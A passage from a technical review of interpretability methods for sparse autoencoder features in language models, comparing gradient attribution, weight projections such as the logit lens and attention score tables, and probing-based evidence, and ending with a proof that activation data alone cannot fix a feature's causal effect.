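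These low figures are weak evidence against gradients. A probe reads the activations from outside the model, so its gradient contains no information about the model's later layers. A feature could have a high attribution for the probe and no effect on the model. A gradient can only show whether the model uses a feature if it passes through the model.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can be zero, the feature's usual level, or the feature's activation on a second prompt. Marks and colleagues use a second prompt when they have a natural pair, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and zero when they have only one prompt.

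Suppose the metric is the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are" after "The teacher", and we compare this prompt with "The teachers". A hypothetical feature for schools has a sensitivity of 0.5 and an activation of 8 on both prompts. A hypothetical feature for singular nouns has a sensitivity of 3, and its activation is 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". Both features have a usual activation level of 1.

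| Baseline | Attribution of schools feature | Attribution of singular feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Usual level | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| "The teachers" | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The schools feature ranks first when compared with the usual level but scores zero when compared with the second prompt, because it doesn't differ between the two prompts. A well-matched pair is meant to remove whatever the prompts have in common, so a feature can be essential to the output and still score zero.

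With a pair of prompts, the gradient also depends on which prompt is used to compute it. Suppose features A and B both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If the output requires both features, so that M = A × B, the gradient for A is B, which is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If either feature is enough, so that M = A + B − A × B, the gradient for A is 1 − B, which is 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one.

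Nanda describes the same asymmetry for patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Patching into the run on the original prompt shows which parts are *necessary* for that prompt's answer, and patching into the run on the altered prompt shows which are *sufficient* to restore it. Marks and colleagues take the gradient on the original prompt, while Nanda's main version takes it on the altered one.

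### Combining tokens and prompts

A feature has one attribution for each token of each prompt, but to rank features, we need a single number for each. Attributions within one layer add up, so it is natural to sum them over a prompt's tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, like Shu and colleagues, use the average instead, which gives less weight to brief contributions in long prompts. A feature that contributes 3 on one token and nothing elsewhere averages 0.3 over 10 tokens and 0.03 over 100, though its effect is the same.

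Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate when all their examples follow one template, so that the subject of the sentence always falls in the same place. For other data, they sum over tokens and then average over examples.

Effects can cancel when averaged over prompts. If a feature raises M by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute effect is 2. The signed average is suited to finding features that consistently push towards some behaviour. The average absolute effect also finds features that matter on each prompt but push in different directions. Marks and colleagues take absolute values only after averaging, which would still miss the feature in this example because its average is already 0. Shu and colleagues keep only features with a positive influence, so they exclude any feature that worked against the model's answer.

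Signed averages can also go wrong when the baseline is the mean. If M is linear, a feature's attribution is a constant times its distance from its mean. These distances average to nearly zero over prompts from the same distribution as the baseline, leaving little except sampling noise. This may partly explain why averaged attributions for the linear probe in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the direction of the steering effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid this problem by comparing a selected group of prompts with a much broader average.

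Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged attributions with those for individual sentences. In each of 100 sentences, they ablated active features and checked whether attribution predicted the direction of the change. For the linear probe, the mean correlation was 0.14 with the sentence's own attributions and −0.31 with the averages. Restricting the test to active features mattered because an average over many sentences can't show which features are inactive in a particular sentence.

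Averaging over prompts helps because the scores from a single prompt are noisy. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that SAE features, unlike the pixels of an image, keep their identity from one input to the next, so averaging their scores is meaningful.

### Choosing completions

To isolate a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two completions of the same prompt, C with the behaviour and C′ without it, and subtract one attribution from the other. A language model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so on the prompt both completions share the same a. Only the gradients differ, and the subtraction gives

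−((g − g′)·d_i)((a − ā)·d_i)

where g and g′ are the gradients for C and C′. A feature that makes any fluent English answer more likely should have similar gradients for both completions and mostly cancel. A feature that favors C over C′ remains. In one of their two case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and in the other over 148 pairs. Both used a single model, without the comparison model that OpenAI's earlier method required.

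Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions that the model itself wrote, because attribution is about which features caused the model's output. If a person or another model wrote the text, the gradient still shows which features would make that text more likely, but the model never produced it, so its features can't have caused it. Supplied text is less of a problem for sensitivity, which is about what the features could cause.

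Researchers looking for features to steer with often use supplied text. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues describe writing a prompt by hand and choosing sets of "positive" and "negative" next tokens. They took the gradient of the logit difference and sorted features by activation times gradient. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 131,072 features, this quickly turned up features for profanity and other unsafe content. Clamping the profanity feature to negative values made the model swear much less.

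### Keeping the error term

The part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the output too. Multiplying the formula for x by the gradient splits the first-order total into separate contributions:

g·x = g·b_dec + f_1 (g·d_1) + … + f_n (g·d_n) + g·e

The last term is the attribution of whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the features contribute 6, the error term 4 and the offset nothing, even perfectly ranked features account for only 60% of the total.

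*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes the same point with what it calls a complete cut, a set of variables through which all of an effect has to pass. The features at one layer form a complete cut only together with the reconstruction errors at every token. The paper traces the effect of steering by multiplying two rates for each feature: how fast its activation changes with the steering strength, and how fast the output changes with the activation.

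Shu and colleagues run the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so their gradients come from a model with somewhat damaged activations, which may use its features differently from the original. Marks and colleagues keep the error terms and score them alongside the features. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely reduced the model's performance, so in their models the SAEs had missed something important.

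### The cost of scoring two million features

OpenAI's team typically uses an SAE with two million features. Computing the effect of mean ablation exactly would take a separate forward pass for each feature, or two million passes per completion. Attribution takes one forward and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution takes the equivalent of three forward passes, more than 600,000 times fewer than the exact calculation. If a forward pass took a tenth of a second, the exact calculation would take about 56 hours and attribution 0.3 seconds. Attribution also requires two million dot products at each token, which take about as much compute as running the SAE's encoder.

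The comparison is less extreme for zero ablation, which can skip inactive features. With 300 active features on each of 100 tokens, ablating each one separately would take 30,000 passes, still 10,000 times the compute of attribution. Sensitivity tests can't skip inactive features, because turning one on might change the output.

### From saliency maps to feature circuits

The idea is older than language models. Gao and colleagues trace their use of it to work from 2010 and 2013 on explaining classifiers. That work includes saliency maps, which use the gradient of an image classifier's score to highlight the pixels that most affect the score.

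Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic as a fast approximation to activation patching, which copies one activation at a time from one prompt's run into another's. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the compute needed for activation patching grows in proportion to the number of components. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Attribution patching worked well for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. This is fairly encouraging for SAEs, since one feature is usually a small part of the stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then applied the approximation to the connections between components and pruned the least important connections.

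Marks and colleagues applied the method to SAE features throughout a model, treating every feature and error term at every layer as a node in a graph. They estimated each node's effect on the metric, averaged over examples, and kept the nodes whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. They selected the connections with a similar calculation for pairs of nodes. The resulting graph, called a sparse feature circuit, shows which features affect which others on the way to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues later built related graphs for a replacement model that uses more interpretable components in place of the MLP layers.

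To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average metric, and "nothing" means a model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, in sentences with openings such as "The athlete that the managers like". About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. When the circuits used neurons instead of features, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

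Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the features, because each error term counts as one node but can carry a lot of information. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words that differ between the discovery and test examples.

For one type of sentence, they made the circuit small enough to label every node by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the end of the clause that separates the subject from the verb, and others promoted the matching verb form. This circuit is easy to follow, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

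## The case for reading the weights: decoder directions and later layers

A gradient holds for only one prompt and one output metric, while the model's weights and the SAE's decoder directions are the same on every input. Comparing the two requires no text, so it might show what a feature can do even if nobody has a prompt that activates it.

### Directions that no later layer reads

If a layer's input weights map a direction to zero, adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream doesn't change the layer's output. Suppose the input weights of every later layer map some direction d to zero, and so does the unembedding. If we add a multiple of d to the stream, each later layer's output stays the same, so the stream that reaches the unembedding differs from the original only by that multiple of d, and the logits don't change. The model therefore cannot use a feature whose decoder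 direction is d, even when the feature is present.

The argument has one gap. The model normalizes the stream before each layer, so adding d shrinks everything else the layer reads. If the rest of the stream has length 10 and the feature adds a component of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length rises to about 14.1, and every other signal reaches the layer at 71% of its former strength. A feature with a large enough activation can therefore affect the output even if no weight projects onto it.

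In real models, almost every direction has a nonzero projection onto later weights. The vocabulary is far larger than the residual stream's dimension, so the unembedding normally turns any direction into a change in some logits. Even an attention head, which reads only a small subspace, receives a little of almost every direction. So in practice the claim is that the weaker a direction's projections onto later weights, the less the feature should matter.

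### Projections onto the unembedding, attention heads and MLPs

The simplest projection goes straight to the output. Write N for the model's final normalization and u_v for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token v. The direct effect of feature i on that token's logit is then

u_v · N(d_i)

This calculation, called the logit lens, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) checked one such prediction by ablation, using an SAE they had trained on the last attention layer of a small two-layer model. One feature had "board" as its top token, and it activated on a word that had been followed by "board" earlier in the text. When they ablated the feature across 10 million tokens, 82% of the increase in loss came from places where the next token was "board". This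 was a favourable case, because a feature so close to the output has few indirect paths through which to affect it.

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and it attends most to the tokens with the largest dot products. Features contribute to both vectors. If W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and N is now the normalization before that layer, then

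q_i = W_Q N(d_i)

k_j = W_K N(d_j)

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

where d_head is the number of dimensions in the head. If feature i has activation 2 on the current token and feature j has activation 3 on an earlier one, this pair adds about 6 s_ij to the head's score for the earlier token.

For an MLP with input weights W_in, the projection is W_in N(d_i). Each entry is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to one neuron's input. Whether this changes the neuron's output depends on the activation function. For example, a ReLU neuron still outputs zero when its input rises from −5 to −3. Many newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply two such projections together, so both input matrices matter.

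### How a projection relates to a gradient

Let M be the logit of token v, and leave normalization aside. The stream affects M directly through the unembedding, and also through everything that later layers compute from it. If J is the matrix of rates at which the later layers' combined output changes with the stream, the sensitivity is

∂M/∂f_i = u_v · d_i + u_v · (J d_i)

The first term is the weight projection, which is the same on every input. The second term depends on which neurons are active and where the heads attend. If the projection is 0.5, the sensitivity is 0 on a prompt where the later layers contribute −0.5, and 2.5 on a prompt where they contribute 2. The projection also applies only at the token where the model makes its prediction. A feature at an earlier token can reach M only through attention.

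A gradient therefore combines all later paths on one input, while a weight projection covers one direct path on every input. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 layers follow layer 12, each with an attention layer and an MLP. A signal can go through or skip each of these 26 components, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, routes to the output. A backward pass adds up the first-order effects along all of them.

In the invented example with three features, the projections equal the sensitivities, so weight alignment would rank feature 3 first, although it was inactive.

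### Features with a coherent set of tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, by Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng, applies four projections to whole dictionaries in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three of them project the decoder direction onto the unembedding and the next layer's query and key matrices. The fourth compares the feature's encoder weights with each token's embedding to predict which input tokens activate the feature, so it is evidence about when the feature is present rather than whether the model uses it. None of the four covers an MLP's input weights.

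For the two projections that give a score to every token, Liu and Deng wanted to know whether the top tokens belong together. They settled on three criteria out of 23 candidates:

- *Spelling.* The ten top tokens need few character edits to turn into one another, as with "http" and "https".
- *Embeddings.* The embeddings of those ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- *Concentration.* A softmax over the top 100 scores has low entropy, which means that a few tokens dominate.

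A feature counts as token-coherent if it passes all three. For the unembedding, each cutoff is the median at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. One feature that passes in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled" among its top tokens.

On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B have token-coherent projections onto the unembedding. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer, while the projection from the embeddings shows the reverse. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so an early feature that merely records the current token also lines up with the logit for that token. Llama uses two different matrices, so its early features line up only with the embeddings. In Gemma's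 early layers, alignment with the unembedding may therefore reflect a feature's input and not its effect.

The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. In Gemma 2 9B, half of the features pass if each cutoff moves to the more lenient 25th percentile, and a tenth pass at the 75th. The pattern across layers is much more stable. The concentration criterion is also weak for the projection from the embeddings. For Gemma 2 9B, its cutoff is an entropy of 4.60496, just below the 4.60517 of a perfectly even spread over 100 tokens.

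Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by ablation in eight layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took up to 100 token-coherent features per layer and ran the model on the text that most activates each feature, stopping at the token where its activation peaks. They then ablated the feature and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated another feature in the same layer that was active on the same token, had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, and failed all three criteria.

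The token-coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect on the logit was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison feature. However, the logit belonged to the token-coherent feature's own top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to change it. Token-coherent features also had a much larger effect on the whole next-token distribution, so the choice of token can't explain the entire gap. A difference in activation might explain more of it, because Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations, which also affect the size of the edit. They chose each text because it activates the token-coherent feature most, while the comparison feature only had to be active there.

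### When the top tokens predict the wrong effect

A feature's top logit-lens tokens can be coherent without the feature making the model produce them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 feature whose top five logit-lens tokens are all forms of "primary". When strongly steered with this feature, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers apparently used the direction as information about the current word, and their effect on the output outweighed the direction's direct effect on the logits.

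Arad and colleagues use two scores to separate features like this from ones that control the output. The *input score* measures how well a feature's logit-lens tokens match the tokens that activate it. They take the token on which the feature is most active in each of 20 to 100 texts, and the score is the share of these tokens that appear among the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens.

The *output score* tests whether the feature promotes those 20 tokens. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the best-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

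P = (1 − r/V) p

and subtract the value of P without the intervention. The output score is therefore a hybrid: the weights supply a prediction, and one run of the model tests it.

They scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. This supports the suspicion about Gemma's early layers, where many features have projections onto the unembedding that pick out coherent sets of tokens, but few promote those tokens. Features rarely scored high on both measures. One that did had "contact" as its top token and made the model write "lenses".

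Filtering by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Some of the improvement comes from favouring late layers, where the unfiltered average was already about 0.8. The measure is also somewhat circular, since it counts the same tokens that the output score uses.

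AxBench provides a fairer test, using a language model to grade steered answers for the intended concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. On Gemma 2 9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the lower SAE scores in the original benchmark, not their own unfiltered runs. The filtered averages leave out concepts whose features failed the filter. Plain prompting still scored far higher, at about 1.07.

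### Features for a single word

Features that respond to one word and its variants test weight alignment more cleanly because it is clear which token they should affect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) first used activations to find such features in GPT-2 Small. The average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and the embedding of its top activating token was 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for the rest. The logit lens ranked that token first for 89% of the single-token features and 12% of the rest.

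For the ablations, they chose features from the weights alone. They compared each decoder direction with every token embedding and kept a feature if its best match had a cosine above 0.2 and the relative gap between its best and second-best matches was in the top 1% for that layer. They then zero-ablated each chosen feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the logit of the matched token. The controls were random features from the same SAE with average activations within a factor of two of the chosen features', which makes this a better-controlled comparison than Liu and Deng's.

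Across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers. So a match found in the weights usually predicts the direction of the effect. But the effects are often tiny. In Gemma 2 9B, the average drop was about 0.01 in layers 4 to 8 and between 0.2 and 0.6 in the last ten layers. The median drop across all layers of that model was 0.0055, which changes the token's odds by about half a percent, so it would be a stretch to call most of these features necessary in the ordinary sense.

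Early features had more influence on intermediate layers. In smaller Gemma models, ablating features in the first quarter of the layers disrupted the logit-lens readings of later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablating features in the last quarter did, presumably in part because early features have more layers after them.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether a feature's alignment with a token explains the drop in that token's logit when the feature is ablated. For each single-token feature in five layers of Gemma 2 2B, they ablated the five other features whose decoder directions were closest to it in alignment with the same token. Across 2,950 such ablations, the rank correlation between alignment and the change in the logit was −0.024, which is indistinguishable from zero. Since Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, this is evidence against using the size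 of logit-lens scores to rank features by effect.

The result may not extend to very strong alignment, because nearly all features with very high cosines are single-token features and so could not serve as controls. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the closest controls lowered the token's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so some aspect of the features' geometry evidently matters in that layer.

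### Features that direct attention

A feature can matter without promoting any recognizable token, for example by changing where a head attends. Liu and Deng looked for such features by computing s_ij for every pair of features in the dictionary. For each head, they applied a softmax to each query feature's scores, with every feature in the dictionary as a possible key. A *query specialist* places over 95% of this simulated attention on its ten highest-scoring keys in at least one head. A *key hub* receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention from each of the ten queries that attend to it most.

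| Average share of features | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.54% | 53.82% | 9.75% |
| Key hubs | 2.90% | 6.15% | 0.85% |

The numbers in Gemma rise and fall every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention, and the numbers in Llama don't show this pattern. This is some evidence that the projections reflect how each model works. The lower shares in Llama are harder to interpret. Liu and Deng point out that Llama's dictionary is twice as large as Gemma 2 9B's, so each key has more competitors, and that one concept may be spread over several features.

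In 93% to 100% of pairs in the ablation tests, removing a query specialist changed the head's attention at that token more than removing a comparison feature did. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers. Key hubs, which should affect how much later tokens attend to them, had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, with a median ratio of 9 to 37.

These ratios are large partly because the comparison features had almost no effect. Removing a typical key hub changed the average attention from later tokens by between 0.01 and 0.3 percentage points. The activations were again unmatched. The measurements also stop at the next layer's attention, so they show that the next layer responds to the feature, but not that the model's output changes.

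Attention scores give a reason not to dismiss features without coherent tokens. In most layers of Gemma, features that failed the token criteria had higher attention scores than those that passed. But in Llama's early layers, features that matched input tokens could have the higher scores, perhaps because the model has to pass on information about those tokens.

### Tables of query and key features

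Weights can explain more when combined with activations from real prompts. Kissane and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small for the well-studied task of completing sentences like Nanda's "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Earlier research had found that head 8.6 (in layer 8) helps head 9.9 attend to the right name. Kissane and colleagues took SAE features from the attention output of layer 5, which head 8.6 carries to the end of the sentence, and residual stream features at the names. A pair of features then contributes

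f_i f_j (d_i · A d_j)

to head 9.9's attention score, where the matrix A combines the weights of the two heads. The part in brackets is an entry in a fixed table, with a row for every query feature and a column for every key feature. The activations determine how much each entry counts on a given prompt.

Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance, over 100 prompts, in the score that head 9.9 gives to the second name. All the entries involving SAE error terms together explained about 15%. The pairs are also easy to interpret. In the example, the repeated name, John, first appeared before "and", and features for that fact raise attention to the name after "and", which is Mary. If the sentence instead begins "When Mary and John", the repeated name first appeared after "and", and the corresponding features lower attention to the name in that position, which is now John. Earlier work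 had described head 8.6 only as suppressing attention to the repeated name, so the increase in attention to the other name was a new finding.

This is probably the best use of weights in this literature, because it explains specifically how the model uses a feature. But it covers only one path through two heads, and Kissane and colleagues knew where to look because others had already traced the circuit with interventions.

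### From feature to feature through an MLP

An MLP is not linear, so no fixed table can describe how its output features depend on its input features. The dependence does have a simple form on any one input. Suppose neuron n has input weights a_n, output direction b_n and slope σ′_n, meaning the rate at which its output changes with its input. For an active output feature j with encoder direction w_j, the chain rule gives

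∂f_j/∂f_i = the sum over neurons n of (w_j · b_n) σ′_n (a_n · d_i)

The two dot products depend only on weights, but the slope depends on the input. If one neuron contributes 2 to the derivative when it is on and another contributes −2, the derivative is 2 when only the first is on and 0 when both are. So a large projection onto a neuron's input weights may have no effect on the output features.

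The matrix of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. With ordinary SAEs, each output feature depends on many input features, which makes the computation hard to follow. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and add the Jacobian to the loss:

error in x + error in y + (λ/k²) × (the sum of |∂f_j/∂f_i| over all pairs)

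Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, and each SAE keeps k features active. With k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 feature pairs can have a nonzero derivative on any token. This makes the method practical to compute, since the full matrix for a dictionary of 32,000 features has about a billion entries per token. Training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

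In Pythia-410M, the extra term made large derivatives much rarer and reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, even for ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which ordinary SAEs got similar automatic interpretability scores on trained and random models. If that is right, feature-to-feature dependence reflects what a model has learned in a way that the quality of activation-based labels doesn't.

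A derivative describes only small changes, so they also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from the activation of input features, whose median was 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. But training had pushed most derivatives close to zero, so many of these successes were probably pairs in which the output feature barely changed. The method also covers only one MLP at a time. A strong connection shows that an output feature depends on an input feature, but not whether any later layer uses the output feature.

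### What the weights leave out

Liu and Deng's attention measures cover only the layer directly after the SAE, and they acknowledge that a feature might persist in the stream for a head several layers later to use. Projecting onto every later layer would cover that case with modest extra computation, but it would miss effects that pass through several layers, as with "primary" and "school". Tracing those effects by multiplying weights together requires knowing which neurons are active and where heads attend, so the calculation would need a prompt.

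Normalization is a smaller problem for rankings because, at a given token, it divides every feature's contribution by the same number and so mostly preserves their order. The same activation can still have half the effect in another prompt if the rest of the stream is larger there. Liu and Deng compared attention scores with and without normalizing each decoder direction and found average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98. Both calculations ignore context, so the comparison doesn't test either against the normalization the model applies to a real prompt.

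Weak alignment is hard to interpret because directions overlap by chance. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head reads 64, so on average 8% of a random direction's squared length lies in the part a given head reads. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens had random embeddings, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of roughly 0.17, not far below the 0.2 that Cho and colleagues required. Real embeddings are not random, so a proper baseline would compare a feature with other directions from the same model. Heimersheim imagined a feature for Wikipedia's citation format in a model that never saw Wikipedia. Even that feature would overlap somewhat with every later layer. Alignment with a probe's direction is even weaker evidence, because the probe is not part of the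 model and such alignment can fail to predict behaviour.

Weight alignment also doesn't show whether a feature is ever active. A query specialist might concentrate its simulated attention on ten key features that are never active in the same text. This seems to matter little for single-token features. Cho and colleagues selected 2,872 of them from the weights of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and every one was active on its predicted token at least once in their sample of text. Ablation lowered the token's logit for 88.3% of them. Liu and Deng's ablations can't show whether the problem matters for query specialists and key hubs, because Liu and Deng tested only features for which they already had an activating text.

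## Whether activation data alone can show that a feature is used

Inferring use from activations assumes that a model uses the features that activate. Researchers debated this assumption before SAEs existed, when they commonly used probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Ranking features by their correlation with a label is much like fitting a separate probe to each feature, so the objections to probes apply here too.

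### Decodable properties and used properties

A probe can be accurate because the activations contain the property or because the probe itself has learned the task. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, a control task that a probe can solve only by memorizing the tags. On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo's activations contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, which makes memorizing more useful than it is in real language.

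Even a well-designed control task can show only that a property is in the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was no help with this task, yet probes recovered it from the models with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information apparently came from the pretrained word embeddings, because probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% in models that started with random embeddings.

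In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated both steps until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT predicted words, compared with 94% before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

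| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing them from BERT's last layer did not harm its predictions. Across six properties removed from that layer, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six points are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, predictions got somewhat worse. BERT may use the boundaries early on and leave them in the activations afterwards.

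Removal also has problems. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of them. For detailed parts of speech, the original method had removed 765 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which left BERT almost nothing to use. A more precise method removed 45 directions and lowered word prediction to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech therefore still holds, with better evidence than before.

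Probes sometimes find properties that a model uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's internal state, and the model then got better at matching verbs to their subjects. This is compatible with the result for phrase boundaries, since a model may use only some of the properties that can be decoded from it. The same split appears in newer models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts can often be decoded from Qwen3 14B, but along directions that only weakly control its word predictions. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, find only about 12% overlap between the SAE features that align with a truth probe and those that affect the model's answers.

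### Two models that agree on every prompt

These experiments show that activation data can mislead. Guo and colleagues argue that in general no statistic computed from that data can fix this, because different models can produce exactly the same data.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, h_1 and h_2, and h_2 is 0 on every prompt. Here are two candidates for the function F that turns activations into the output:

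| Activations | Output if F = h_1 | Output if F = h_1 + 7h_2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 0) after adding (0, 1) | 3 | 10 |

Every correlation, AUROC or probe computed from the three prompts is the same for both functions. Yet pushing the activations by one unit along (0, 1) changes the output by 0 for one function and by 7 for the other. A function with any other number in place of the 7, positive or negative, would fit the prompts equally well. The gradient distinguishes the two functions, since it is (1, 0) for the first and (1, 7) for the second.

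In this example h_2 is never active, so the activation data leave open only what it would do if it were active. To ask instead whether an active feature is used, let h_2 be 1 on every prompt, and compare F = h_1 with F = h_1 + 7(h_2 − 1). Both functions give the same output on every prompt, but zero-ablating h_2 lowers the output by 0 under the first and by 7 under the second. One might object that zero ablation tests a situation that never occurs, since no prompt sets h_2 to 0. Mean ablation would leave h_2 at 1 and change nothing under either function.

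That reply fails when two features always rise and fall together. If h_1 = h_2 on every prompt, F = h_1 and F = h_2 fit the data equally well. In either case, both features correlate perfectly with the output, but the model uses only one of them. If each feature averages 2 over the dataset and equals 3 on a given prompt, mean-ablating h_1 on that prompt lowers the output by 1 if F = h_1 and leaves it unchanged if F = h_2. Real dictionaries come close to having such features when they spread one concept over several features.

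### The general result

An intervention adds an edit Δ to the activations. Guo and colleagues want to know its first-order effect, the average over prompts of Δ·g, where g is the gradient of the output. For one unit of steering, this effect is the feature's average sensitivity. For zero ablation, it is the feature's average attribution with the sign reversed, because ablation removes the feature.

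Let V be the span of the differences between the activations of natural prompts. In the table above, V contains only multiples of (1, 0). The proposition is that if the average edit isn't in V, the activations and outputs on natural prompts are compatible with every real value of the first-order effect.

The proof generalizes the example. Take the activations x_1 of one prompt and any direction z at right angles to V, and define

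F_new(x) = F(x) + z·(x − x_1)

For any natural prompt, x − x_1 lies in V, so the added term is zero and the outputs don't change. But the gradient changes by z everywhere, so the first-order effect changes by z·ū, where ū is the average edit. If ū is not in V, we can choose z to make this change as large as we like, in either direction. The true effect of the intervention also changes by the same amount.

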